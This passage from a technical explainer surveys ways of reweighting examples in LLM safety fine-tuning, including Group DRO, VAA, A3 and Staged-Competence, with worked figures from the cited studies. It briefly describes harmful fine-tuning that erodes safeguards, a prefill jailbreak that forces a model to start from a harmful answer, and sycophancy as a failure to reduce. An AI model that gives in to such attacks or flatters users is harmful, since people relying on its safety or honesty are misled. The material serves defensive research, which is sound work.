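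Tran and colleagues could not have predicted from the training data that adult content would be the weak category. It had about as many examples as other categories, and its labels were not unusually poor, so a developer who fixed the category weights before training would have had no reason to raise this one. Strengthening safety training as a whole to fix the problem also reduced helpfulness. One model, beaver-7b-v2.0, reached 77.9% on adult content and at least 94.9% on every other category, but when GPT-4 judged helpfulness, it preferred this model's answers to the original model's only 40% of the time.

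In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that safety reinforcement learning also strengthened Qwen3-4B unevenly. Drawing out harmful responses took about five times as much computation in the most resistant harm category as in the least resistant, and they suspect skewed training data is the cause.

### How a group average dilutes a wrong label

Suppose group $g$ has a share $q_g$ of the total weight, and a fraction $\nu_g$ of its labels are wrong. If all examples within a group count equally, the wrong labels' share of the total weight is

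$$\sum_g q_g \nu_g \le \max_g \nu_g.$$

However the weights move between groups, this share can't exceed the error rate of the worst-labelled group.

We can illustrate this by dividing the invented dataset of 1,000 examples into ten harm categories of 100. All 80 hard valid examples go in the malware category, and two mislabelled examples go in every category. The average loss is then 1.30 for malware and 0.18 for each of the other categories.

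| Rule | Hard and valid | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8% | 2% |
| Exponential weights on examples, $\eta = 1$ | 14.7% | 44.7% |
| Exponential weights on groups, $\eta = 1$ | 20.3% | 2% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of examples | 80% | 20% |
| All weight on the worst group | 80% | 2% |

Group weights do better here than the matching rules for single examples, and the mislabelled share stays constant. However, this setup favours group weights because the hard examples all share a category and the labelling errors are spread evenly.

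*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reason to prefer groups. The worst case over single examples may consist of outliers, but the worst case over groups can only be a mixture of groups the developer chose. If those groups are kinds of requests that users make, the worst mixture is at least a plausible test set.

### The Group DRO update

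Group DRO is DRO with weights on predefined groups. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

The sum is linear in $q$, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Switching entirely to that group at each step can make training unstable. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues developed moves the weights gradually. At step $t$, it effectively chooses the $q$ that maximises

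$$\sum_g q_g L_g - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_g q_g \log\frac{q_g}{q_g^{(t-1)}},$$

where the penalty is for departing from the previous weights, and not from equal weights as in the exponential rule for single examples. Setting the derivative for each $q_g$ to zero now gives $\log q_g = \log q_g^{(t-1)} + \eta L_g + \text{constant}$. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 removes the constant:

$$q_g^{(t)} = \frac{q_g^{(t-1)} e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h^{(t-1)} e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

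Each group's new weight is proportional to its old weight times $e^{\eta L_g}$. The program then updates the model, multiplying each group's gradient by its new weight. Sagawa and colleagues measured less than 5% extra running time per epoch from this reweighting.

Here are three steps with $\eta = 1$ on three harm categories, using invented losses. The loss for malware falls as the category's weight grows, and the loss for hate speech rises a little because the model trains on it less.

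| Step | Losses (hate speech, fraud, malware) | New weights (hate speech, fraud, malware) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.50, 1.20 | 19.7%, 26.6%, 53.6% |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.80 | 13.6%, 22.4%, 64.0% |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 | 12.1%, 22.0%, 66.0% |

In the first step, the three factors are $e^{0.2} = 1.22$, $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ and $e^{1.2} = 3.32$. They add up to 6.19, so the malware group's weight is $3.32/6.19$, or 53.6%. By the third step, the malware loss is barely above the others, but its weight still rises. The weight will fall only when the malware loss drops below roughly the weighted average of all three losses.

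The weights lag behind the losses because the update compounds. After $t$ steps from equal weights, $q_g$ is proportional to $e^{\eta S_g}$, where $S_g$ is the sum of the group's losses over those steps. When single examples were weighted, similar compounding made a few wrongly labeled examples account for almost all of the invented dataset in two rounds. Weighting groups is safer only if training can bring their losses close together. With $\eta = 0.01$, a group whose loss stays 0.3 above that of the other two will have 20 times the weight of each after 1,000 steps, or 91% of the total.

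### Groups that are badly drawn, tiny or noisy

Group weights do nothing when the hard examples are spread evenly across the groups. If each of the ten categories in the invented dataset had eight hard valid examples, all ten would have an average loss of 0.29 and keep equal weights. This could easily happen when the difficulty comes from style, since requests in verse, for example, may concern burglary, fraud or malware. A developer who grouped only by topic would not see that verse is the problem.

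Grouping by loss has the opposite fault, because it puts the mislabelled examples together. Giving all the weight to a group of the hardest 100 examples in the invented dataset is the same as applying CVaR to the worst 10%.

A group can also be noisy because of how its examples were collected. Suppose the keyword filter that flags "shoot" produced all 20 wrong labels, all in a weapons category of 100 examples. If the other 80 were easy, the category's average loss would be 0.88, against about 0.22 for the rest of the dataset. Group DRO would keep moving weight to this category, and the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight would climb from 2% towards 20%. The category's weight would stop growing if the model learned to refuse wedding photographers, which the developer wanted to avoid.

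Averaging the loss over a tiny group does little to dilute an outlier. Changing one easy example into a mislabelled one raises the average loss by 0.04 in a group of 100 but by about 1.0 in a group of four. The model is also more likely to memorise the examples in a small group because it sees each one more often. If a group of 30 receives half the weight in a run that draws 1,000 examples, each of its members will appear about 17 times.

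Sagawa and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting on Waterbirds, where the smallest of the four groups has only 56 training images. Even with strong regularisation, accuracy in that group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, while the gap in the largest group was 1.0 point. They therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. With $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.05 to the loss of a group of 1,400. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

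This adjustment is risky for safety data without an audit. It gives small groups even more weight, on the assumption that their labels are right and the model only needs to fit them better. A developer with only four examples in a category would do better to collect more examples or merge the category with a related one.

### Group DRO needs a model that can't fit everything

Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, so the difficult groups are those where relying on such words gives the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage test accuracy in the worst group, first for ordinary training and then for Group DRO.

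| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both ordinary training and Group DRO fit nearly every training example, so almost no loss remained in any group for the weights to act on. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brought no improvement in this setting. That is true for CelebA and MultiNLI, but Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds. When stronger regularisation or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the worst group for a better average, while Group DRO did not. A one-epoch safety run is a form of early stopping, so it should favour Group DRO.

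Adapting the weights during training also worked better than fixing them. Sagawa and colleagues' baseline sampled every group equally often, which gives rare groups extra weight whether or not they are hard. In a separate comparison with more tuning, this baseline came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training and far below the 77.7% from Group DRO. The rare group seems to have received too much weight there, which hurt performance on the others.

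### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, apply Group DRO to safety examples that a model learns and later loses. They consider a company that trains a model for safety and then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. If that data includes harmful examples, the model can lose much of its safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it. The method, VAA, prepares the model before the customer gets it:

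1. *Simulate the damage.* Take a model that already has safety training and fine-tune it on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 10% harmful examples mixed in.
2. *Count the forgetting.* Check the model's response to every safety prompt repeatedly during this run. Count how often a prompt that was safe at the start draws a harmful response.
3. *Split the data.* Put every example with a count above zero in a "vulnerable" group and the rest in an "invulnerable" one.
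4. *Sample the worse group.* Start the safety training proper with a probability of one half for each group. At each step, draw a group, train on examples from it, and raise its probability according to its loss.
5. *Perturb the parameters.* Before computing the update, shift the model a short distance in the direction that most increases the group's loss. Lower the loss at this shifted point, so that the safe behaviour survives small changes to the model.

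The objective for group $g$ in the last two steps is

$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_g(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_g(\theta + \epsilon_g), \qquad \epsilon_g = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_g(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_g(\theta)\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of the shift. Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the shift, and gradually raises it to 1. The sampler uses the Group DRO update with one change. It only has a new loss for the group it drew, so it replaces that group's loss with $f_g/q_g$. A group drawn 10% of the time then gets a tenfold adjustment each time, which makes the average adjustment correct.

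The split depends on harmful responses rather than loss, which keeps some mislabeled examples out of the vulnerable group. If the target response to a prompt about a wedding photographer is a refusal, the model may stop refusing during the simulation, but a good judge won't call its answer harmful, so the example stays in the invulnerable group. A drawback is that prompts the starting model already answers harmfully also count as invulnerable, because their score can't get any worse, even though they are the clearest failures in the dataset.

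Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safety examples. They then simulated customers fine-tuning it on four tasks, which were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories (AG News), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). In each case, 10% of the customer's data was harmful. The table gives the ASR on unseen harmful prompts after this fine-tuning. RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster are earlier methods also meant to protect a model before customers fine-tune it.

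| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average ASR | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 30.5% | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| RepNoise | 27.9% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 34.7% | 32.9% | 54.3% |
| Vaccine | 27.7% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| Booster | 25.9% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 56.2% |
| VAA | 20.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 27.1% | 24.8% | 56.8% |

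VAA had the lowest ASR on every task, with no loss in the average task score. It also lowered the ASR from 23.1% to 12.4% when the SST-2 data contained no harmful examples. The split computed on Llama also helped another model. When Chen and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR after five epochs of customer fine-tuning was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% after ordinary safety training. That model is still far from safe, since it answers more than a fifth of harmful prompts.

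They also tested which parts of the method mattered, using SST-2.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full VAA | 20.0% |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Fixed sampling, by inverse group size | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0% |

Removing the groups eliminated about half of the improvement over ordinary training, so the other half probably comes from the perturbation. Training only on the vulnerable group did worse than using all the data without groups. This result is direct evidence against keeping only the hard examples, although the model also had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

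The result for fixed sampling is harder to explain. With two groups, sampling by inverse group size means drawing from each group half the time, which is also how VAA's sampler starts. The gap of nearly nine points would then have to come from how VAA's sampling changes afterwards, though some of it could be variation between training runs, since the published table gives only one figure for each version.

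Swapping 10% of the examples changed the ASR by only one point, which is within sampling error. Chen and colleagues report testing on 1,000 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points. But 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts can't produce a score of 32.87%, the unrounded figure for ordinary training. The scores fit about 500 prompts better, which would make the standard error about 1.8 points. Either way, swapping examples tests only the effect of errors in the grouping, not the effect of wrong targets.

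The two measures, ASR and task score, do not test for over-refusal. A model could classify film reviews perfectly and still refuse every harmless question about knives. VAA also takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, plus the simulated fine-tuning.

### Prompt-GDRO

Harm categories and forgetting groups stay fixed during training, but a prompt's difficulty changes as the model improves. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore regroups the prompts as training goes on. The paper tests this method, Prompt-GDRO, on mathematical reasoning, not on safety.

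The program keeps a running estimate of how often the model solves each prompt in at least one of eight attempts, and it uses this estimate to put the prompt in one of ten bins. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so random variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth. Each bin $b$ has a score $S_b$, which the program updates with the average loss $\bar\ell_b$ of the bin's prompts in the current batch:

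$$S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_b + \beta\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad w_b = \exp\big(\eta\,\mathrm{clip}(S_b, -C, C)\big).$$

Here, clip limits the score to the range from $-C$ to $C$. A second cap limits the weight $w_b$ itself.

Using the average corrects for how common each bin is. Suppose a batch has 60 easy prompts with a loss of 0.2 and four hard ones with a loss of 1.0. The easy bin has the higher total, 12 against 4, so a rule based on totals would upweight the prompts the model already handles. Using the average upweights the hard bin instead. Panaganti and colleagues can also divide by the bin's share of the batch, which gives rare bins even more weight. Because $S_b$ is a moving average and not a running sum, the weights don't compound as they do in the original Group DRO update.

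Difficulty bins would normally group the bad examples together, but the underlying reinforcement learning offers some protection. As in HAIR, training reinforces only the responses that score above the average for their prompt, here the average of four responses. If a prompt has a wrong answer key and all four responses fail, each score equals the average, so the reward contributes nothing to the update, however large the bin's weight. The protection ends when one response happens to match the wrong key, since training then reinforces that response with the extra weight of a hard bin. In safety training, the equivalent would be an occasional refusal of a harmless question mislabeled as one to refuse.

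Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. The percentage of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7 to 55.7 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3 to 63.7 for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0 to 67.6 for the one with 8 billion. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat high. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with an earlier version of group weighting and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The earlier version concentrated on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread its weight over about 24.

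It is unclear whether the method would work as well for refusals. A program can check a mathematical answer against a key, but safety fine-tuning would have to rely on a judge.

### A3, an agent that sets the group weights

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, replace the formula with a language-model agent. A3 stands for Automated Alignment Agent, and the project came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. It begins with a single example of unsafe behaviour and proceeds as follows:

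1. A language model describes why the example led to unsafe behaviour. This description is the first hypothesis, and it defines a category of prompts that should cause the same failure.
2. The agent proposes new hypotheses, each with at most two changes from an existing one. It takes into account how often earlier hypotheses caused failures and how often the model was overcautious on harmless versions.
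3. For each hypothesis, Bloom, a tool for generating safety tests, writes 20 harmful prompts. The agent replaces the harmful parts to make 20 harmless counterparts.
4. After ten rounds with five or six new hypotheses each, the agent divides the data into about 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The training and validation prompts come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses hypotheses that are absent from training and clearly different from the rest.
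5. A fine-tuning agent chooses a weight for each hypothesis, the proportion of ordinary instruction data, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the low-rank adapters. It trains the model, examines the results and chooses again, for 30 rounds.

The targets were a failure rate below 5%, a drop of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks and, within those limits, as few false positives as possible, meaning overcautious responses to harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses. This arrangement could handle a noisy group better than Group DRO does, because an agent can lower a hypothesis's weight again if raising it brings no improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

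Applying A3 to Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct substantially reduced three kinds of failure: giving in to a user's false claims (sycophancy), taking sides on political questions, and complying with prompts that combine several simple jailbreaks. The sycophancy rate fell to 5.3% on the unseen hypotheses, just above the target, with 1.1% false positives. On an independent test of sycophancy, the rate dropped from 68% to 42%, while a measure of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two capability benchmarks hardly changed.

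The results were weaker for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which lost its general abilities much more easily. With the settings that had suited Qwen, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. The agent therefore used 85% of the training budget for ordinary instruction data and only 15% for the safety problem. The sycophancy failure rate fell by just over 2% and false positives by 6%. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety data in the main post-training run instead of adding it afterwards.

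A3 also includes a rare comparison with hard-example selection. Zhang and colleagues used Bloom to generate ten times as many prompts as they needed and kept the 10% that drew the worst responses from the model. They rewrote those responses to be safe and fine-tuned on the result. On the combined jailbreaks, the failure rate was 19% on the validation set and 12.7% on the unseen hypotheses, both well above the 5% target. False positive rates were 8.3% and 0.9%, respectively.

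The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that training on the hardest examples fails. Bloom generated its prompts without adapting to earlier results, whereas A3's agent kept searching for new kinds of failure. The validation prompts came from hypotheses used to train A3's model but not the other model. A3 also had 30 rounds to find good settings. Zhang and colleagues credit both the adaptive data and the reweighting, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

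The source of the data may well matter more than selecting hard examples. Fine-tuning Qwen on an existing sycophancy dataset, with the same settings that had worked for A3's data, left the failure rate higher than before training. Isolating the effect of hard selection would require training a second model on a random 10% of the same Bloom prompts, with the same rewriting and settings, and comparing it with the model trained on the hardest 10%.

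## Giving the hardest examples less weight

Group weights dilute the effect of wrong labels, but they still steer training towards the groups with the highest loss. Some researchers have instead reduced the influence of the hardest examples by leaving them out, introducing them last, or using a set of trusted examples to decide which ones should count.

### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, ranks preference pairs by validation loss and then runs DPO on the easiest 50%. A pair's validation loss is its loss under a model trained on the other half of the data. They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public set of general preference pairs. The table gives win rates in percent, first for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and then for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On both benchmarks, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of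 a version of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5 / 15.5 | 15.1 / 18.2 | 10.4 / 15.9 |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1 / 15.9 | 15.4 / 19.1 | 10.9 / 16.2 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 / 25.3 | 27.1 / 24.9 | 17.0 / 24.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, dropping half the data raised the win rate by 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. Some of these gains came from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. Adjusting for length reduces them to 12.0 and 6.7 points. They may still be slightly high, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff after an experiment on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge. On Arena-Hard, which wasn't used to choose the cutoff, the gains were 6.6 and 8.2 points.

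The gains came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs. In experiments on four models and two datasets, training on only the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in order of difficulty.

However, the model can miss what it would have learned from the hard pairs, many of which involve mathematics. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, but only by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

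None of these benchmarks measures refusals, so the results don't show whether dropping hard safety examples makes a model safer. The loss in mathematics suggests a risk. If the requests in verse are among the hardest half of a safety dataset, the model will get no training on them.

### Limited capacity or wrong labels

Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to limited model capacity rather than label noise. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of examples did not help, but that doesn't rule out label noise. Even if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would have made the labels worse, because 70% would then be wrong.

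The second row of the table above reports a better test, in which a separate reward model picked out the pairs that looked mislabelled and only those labels were reversed. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by just 0.6 and 0.4 points. This is evidence against label noise as the main cause, provided the reward model could find the errors.

Other evidence in the paper suggests label noise. Gao and colleagues printed the three pairs with the highest validation loss and judged two of them mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase, and the chosen response adds a long paragraph about the Alaskan coast. Three pairs from around the 60% mark of the loss ranking had correct labels but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Six pairs are far too few to draw a conclusion, but the two explanations could both be right. Difficult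 pairs may be in the upper middle of the ranking, and many of the errors at the very top.

The strongest argument for limited capacity is that the best share of data to keep rose with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. All three models trained on the same dataset, with the same wrong labels. But each model also produced its own ranking, and a larger model may be better at ranking wrong labels last. If 15% of the labels were wrong, a perfect ranking would put them all in the last 15% of the data, while a poor one might scatter them over the last 35%. The best cutoff would then rise with model size even if capacity made no difference.

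A developer could separate these explanations by training the 3-billion-parameter model on the 14-billion-parameter model's ranking. If the best share stayed near 64%, the limit would be capacity, and if it rose towards 81%, the limit would be the quality of the ranking. Gao and colleagues tried the reverse, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking. The larger model did slightly worse than with its own ranking, which fits both explanations.

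### Leaving the hardest pairs until last

Kumar and colleagues keep the hardest pairs but introduce them late. Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts safety pairs by preference alignment margin, which measures how much closer the model's own answer is to the safe response than to the unsafe one. It then trains as follows:

1. Divide the sorted pairs into three equal buckets, from easy to hard.
2. Train on the easy bucket with DPO for five epochs' worth of steps. Start with its easiest pairs and gradually admit the rest.
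3. Replace DPO's frozen reference model with a copy of the newly trained model.
4. Do the same with the middle bucket and then the hard one.

Within a bucket of $N$ pairs, the pair ranked $r$ from easiest to hardest has difficulty $d = (r-1)/(N-1)$. At step $t$ of $T$, the program samples only from pairs with $d \le c(t)$, where

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}, \qquad c_0 = 0.01.$$

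Half of the bucket is available after a quarter of the steps, and 90% after 81%, so the hardest tenth appears only in the last fifth of the stage.

This schedule also reduces how often the model sees the hard pairs. Let $s = t/T$, and ignore the tiny $c_0$. The pool at time $s$ contains a fraction $\sqrt{s}$ of the bucket, so each pair in it is $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as likely to be drawn as it would be from the full bucket. A pair of difficulty $d$ enters the pool at $s = d^2$. If the program samples uniformly from the pool, the pair's total number of draws, relative to the average, is

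$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d).$$

The easiest pair in a bucket therefore appears about ten times in the equivalent of five epochs, a pair at $d = 0.9$ about once, and the hardest almost never. Over all three stages, the hardest tenth of the dataset receives about 3% of the draws. So Staged-Competence nominally keeps the hardest pairs but comes close to dropping some of them.

Replacing the reference model also resets every margin to zero and every pair's gradient factor to 0.5, their values at the start of training. The penalty for moving away from the reference restarts too, so the model can move further from its original parameters than it could in a single stage.

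Kumar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPO and three partial versions, using the same total number of steps in nearly every case. They started from models that others had stripped of their built-in safeguards. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over three training runs and three benchmarks of harmful prompts that differ from the training data.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
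|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Three buckets and new references, random order within each bucket | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Growing pool, one stage, fixed reference | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence reduced the average ASR by 13.6 points. Under five jailbreak attacks, it cut the ASR by 16.5 points, from 37.4% to 20.9%. One of these attacks forces the model to begin its response with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful answer. On Qwen3-8B, this attack succeeded 60.0% of the time after ordinary DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence.

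The growing pool alone accounted for 9.6 of the 13.6 points, more than either of the other partial versions. It also samples hard pairs the least, so part of the benefit may come from training less on them. However, most of its advantage over the other partial versions came from Qwen3-8B, and the fixed order did better on Llama-3-8B.

Two comparisons are missing: the same stages and reference updates with pairs assigned to buckets at random, and ordinary DPO with a weaker penalty for leaving the reference. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the order of difficulty and how much from letting the model move further. Further movement is a plausible explanation because Staged-Competence lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and because Kumar and colleagues had to shorten the stages for Yi-1.5-9B when five epochs made its answers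 worse.

The method also helped with kinds of request that were rare in training. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the ASR fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the other categories it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The drop in percentage points was larger in the rare categories, as Kumar and colleagues emphasise, but the proportional drops were almost the same, at 75% and 73%. The method therefore seems to have made the model safer in general, without especially favouring rare categories.

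Its results for different model sizes conflict with the capacity explanation. If hard pairs do damage because small models can't learn them, postponing them should help small models most. Instead, the reduction in ASR grew with model size, from 1.6 points for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to 13 points with 4 billion and 29 points with 8 billion. These are single runs, and the results for the largest model vary a lot. Its ASR after Staged-Competence was 4.0% in this experiment but 13.3% in the main experiment, which used slightly less training data.

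On a larger and apparently noisier dataset built from BeaverTails, another public safety collection, the ASR fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen3-8B but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama-3-8B. Developers should also expect a much smaller improvement if their model already has safety training. When Kumar and colleagues used the original models with their safeguards intact, ordinary DPO alone brought the ASR to 6.7% or less on every benchmark, and the largest further improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%.

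### Larger margins can accompany worse safety

Staged-Competence produced margins between safe and unsafe responses about 2.5 times as large as those from ordinary DPO. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these margins indicate greater confidence in telling the two apart. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger margin can also be a sign of overfitting.

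They measured how strongly each response depends on its prompt by estimating mutual information, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with the prompt. They then split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into one half where the chosen and rejected responses had similar estimates and another where the estimates were very different, and ran DPO on each half.

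The half with very different values produced larger margins during training but a less safe model. For Mistral-7B, the share of safe responses was 1.28 percentage points lower on StrongReject and 4 points lower on the harmful prompts in XSTest. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 313 and 200 prompts, so these differences amount to about four and eight prompts, which is weak evidence that this half makes the model less safe.

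Their method, Balanced DPO, changes the weights of the two responses within each pair. If $I^+$ and $I^-$ are the mutual information values of the safe and unsafe responses, the log-ratio terms in the DPO margin get the weights

$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2(I^-)^{\alpha}}{(I^+)^{\alpha} + (I^-)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2(I^+)^{\alpha}}{(I^+)^{\alpha} + (I^-)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 1.5.$$

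The response that depends more on the prompt gets the smaller weight. If $I^+$ is twice $I^-$, the safe response gets a weight of 0.52 and the unsafe one gets 1.48. For harmful prompts, the safe response usually depended more on the prompt, so the method mostly weakens the pull towards the model refusal and strengthens the push away from the harmful answer. Another factor keeps the overall size of each pair's gradient close to its size in DPO.

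Balanced DPO raised the share of safe responses on StrongReject from 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B, from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B and from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful prompts in XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal. The method's weights act within pairs and don't determine which pairs should count for more, so a developer could combine it with any of the rules for weighting examples.

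### Reducible loss

A second model, trained on trusted data, can help to separate the examples that the model has yet to learn from those that no model should learn. Mindermann and colleagues, whose experiments with switched labels showed how badly selection by loss can fail, proposed the reducible loss:

$$r_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\mathrm{ho}}),$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ho}}$ are the parameters of a model trained only on held-out data. A high $r_i$ means that the current model does badly on an example that the other model handles well. An easy example has a low loss under both models, so $r_i$ is near zero. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both, and $r_i$ is again near zero.

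Selective DPO also uses a loss from a model that did not train on the example, but it uses no trusted data and drops every example on which that loss is high. The reducible loss accounts for what the current model still has to learn. Computing it requires a held-out set with good labels, one extra training run and one pass over the training data to record the second model's losses.

The invented dataset of 1,000 examples shows how much the results depend on the held-out set. The table uses exponential weights with $\eta = 1$, applied first to the ordinary loss and then to the reducible loss. The held-out model has a loss of 0.1 on easy examples and on the hard valid examples that its data cover. On all other examples, it has the same loss as the current model, except in the last row.

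| Score and held-out set | Hard and valid | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 14.7% | 44.7% |
| Reducible loss, all hard cases covered | 26.1% | 1.6% |
| Reducible loss, half of the hard cases covered | 18.0% | 1.8% |
| Reducible loss, all covered but with the same labelling error | 17.2% | 35.1% |

With a good held-out set, the mislabelled examples lose nearly all of their extra weight. But in the third row, the 40 hard examples that the held-out set doesn't cover together get 3.6% of the total weight, less than the 4% they would get with equal weights. If the held-out set has no requests in verse, the score treats the burglar's couplets the same way as a mislabelled example.

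In the last row, the keyword filter that flagged "shoot" also labelled the held-out data. The held-out model has learned to refuse wedding photographers, so its loss on the mislabelled examples is only 0.5, and their reducible loss is 3.5. The mislabelled examples therefore score as worth learning. Setting aside a random part of the training data is not enough to prevent this, so people need to check the held-out labels independently of the process that produced the originals.

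### Learning weights from a safe set

A trusted set can also determine the weights directly. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, consider a company that fine-tunes an already safe model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. SEAL looks for the weights $w_i(\omega)$ that make the fine-tuned model fit a separate safe set as well as possible:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\,z_j^{\mathrm{safe}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

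Here $\omega$ holds one adjustable number for each training example, and $z_j^{\mathrm{safe}}$ is one of the $M$ safe examples. Retraining the model for every possible set of weights would take far too much computation, so the full algorithm trains two models side by side. It trains the first on the weighted data and the safe set, and the second on the weighted data alone. If the first model has a higher loss than the second on an example, learning from the safe set has made that example harder to fit. The algorithm treats this as a sign of conflict and lowers the example's weight. This comparison is close to the reducible loss, which would also be low for such an example.

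In their experiments, Shen and colleagues used a version that needs less compute because it omits the second model. It assumes that the second model would fit every example almost perfectly, so it lowers each example's weight in proportion to its loss under the first model. That assumption is doubtful for ordinary instruction data, where many different answers are equally good. An unusual but harmless example can lose weight simply because it is hard to predict.

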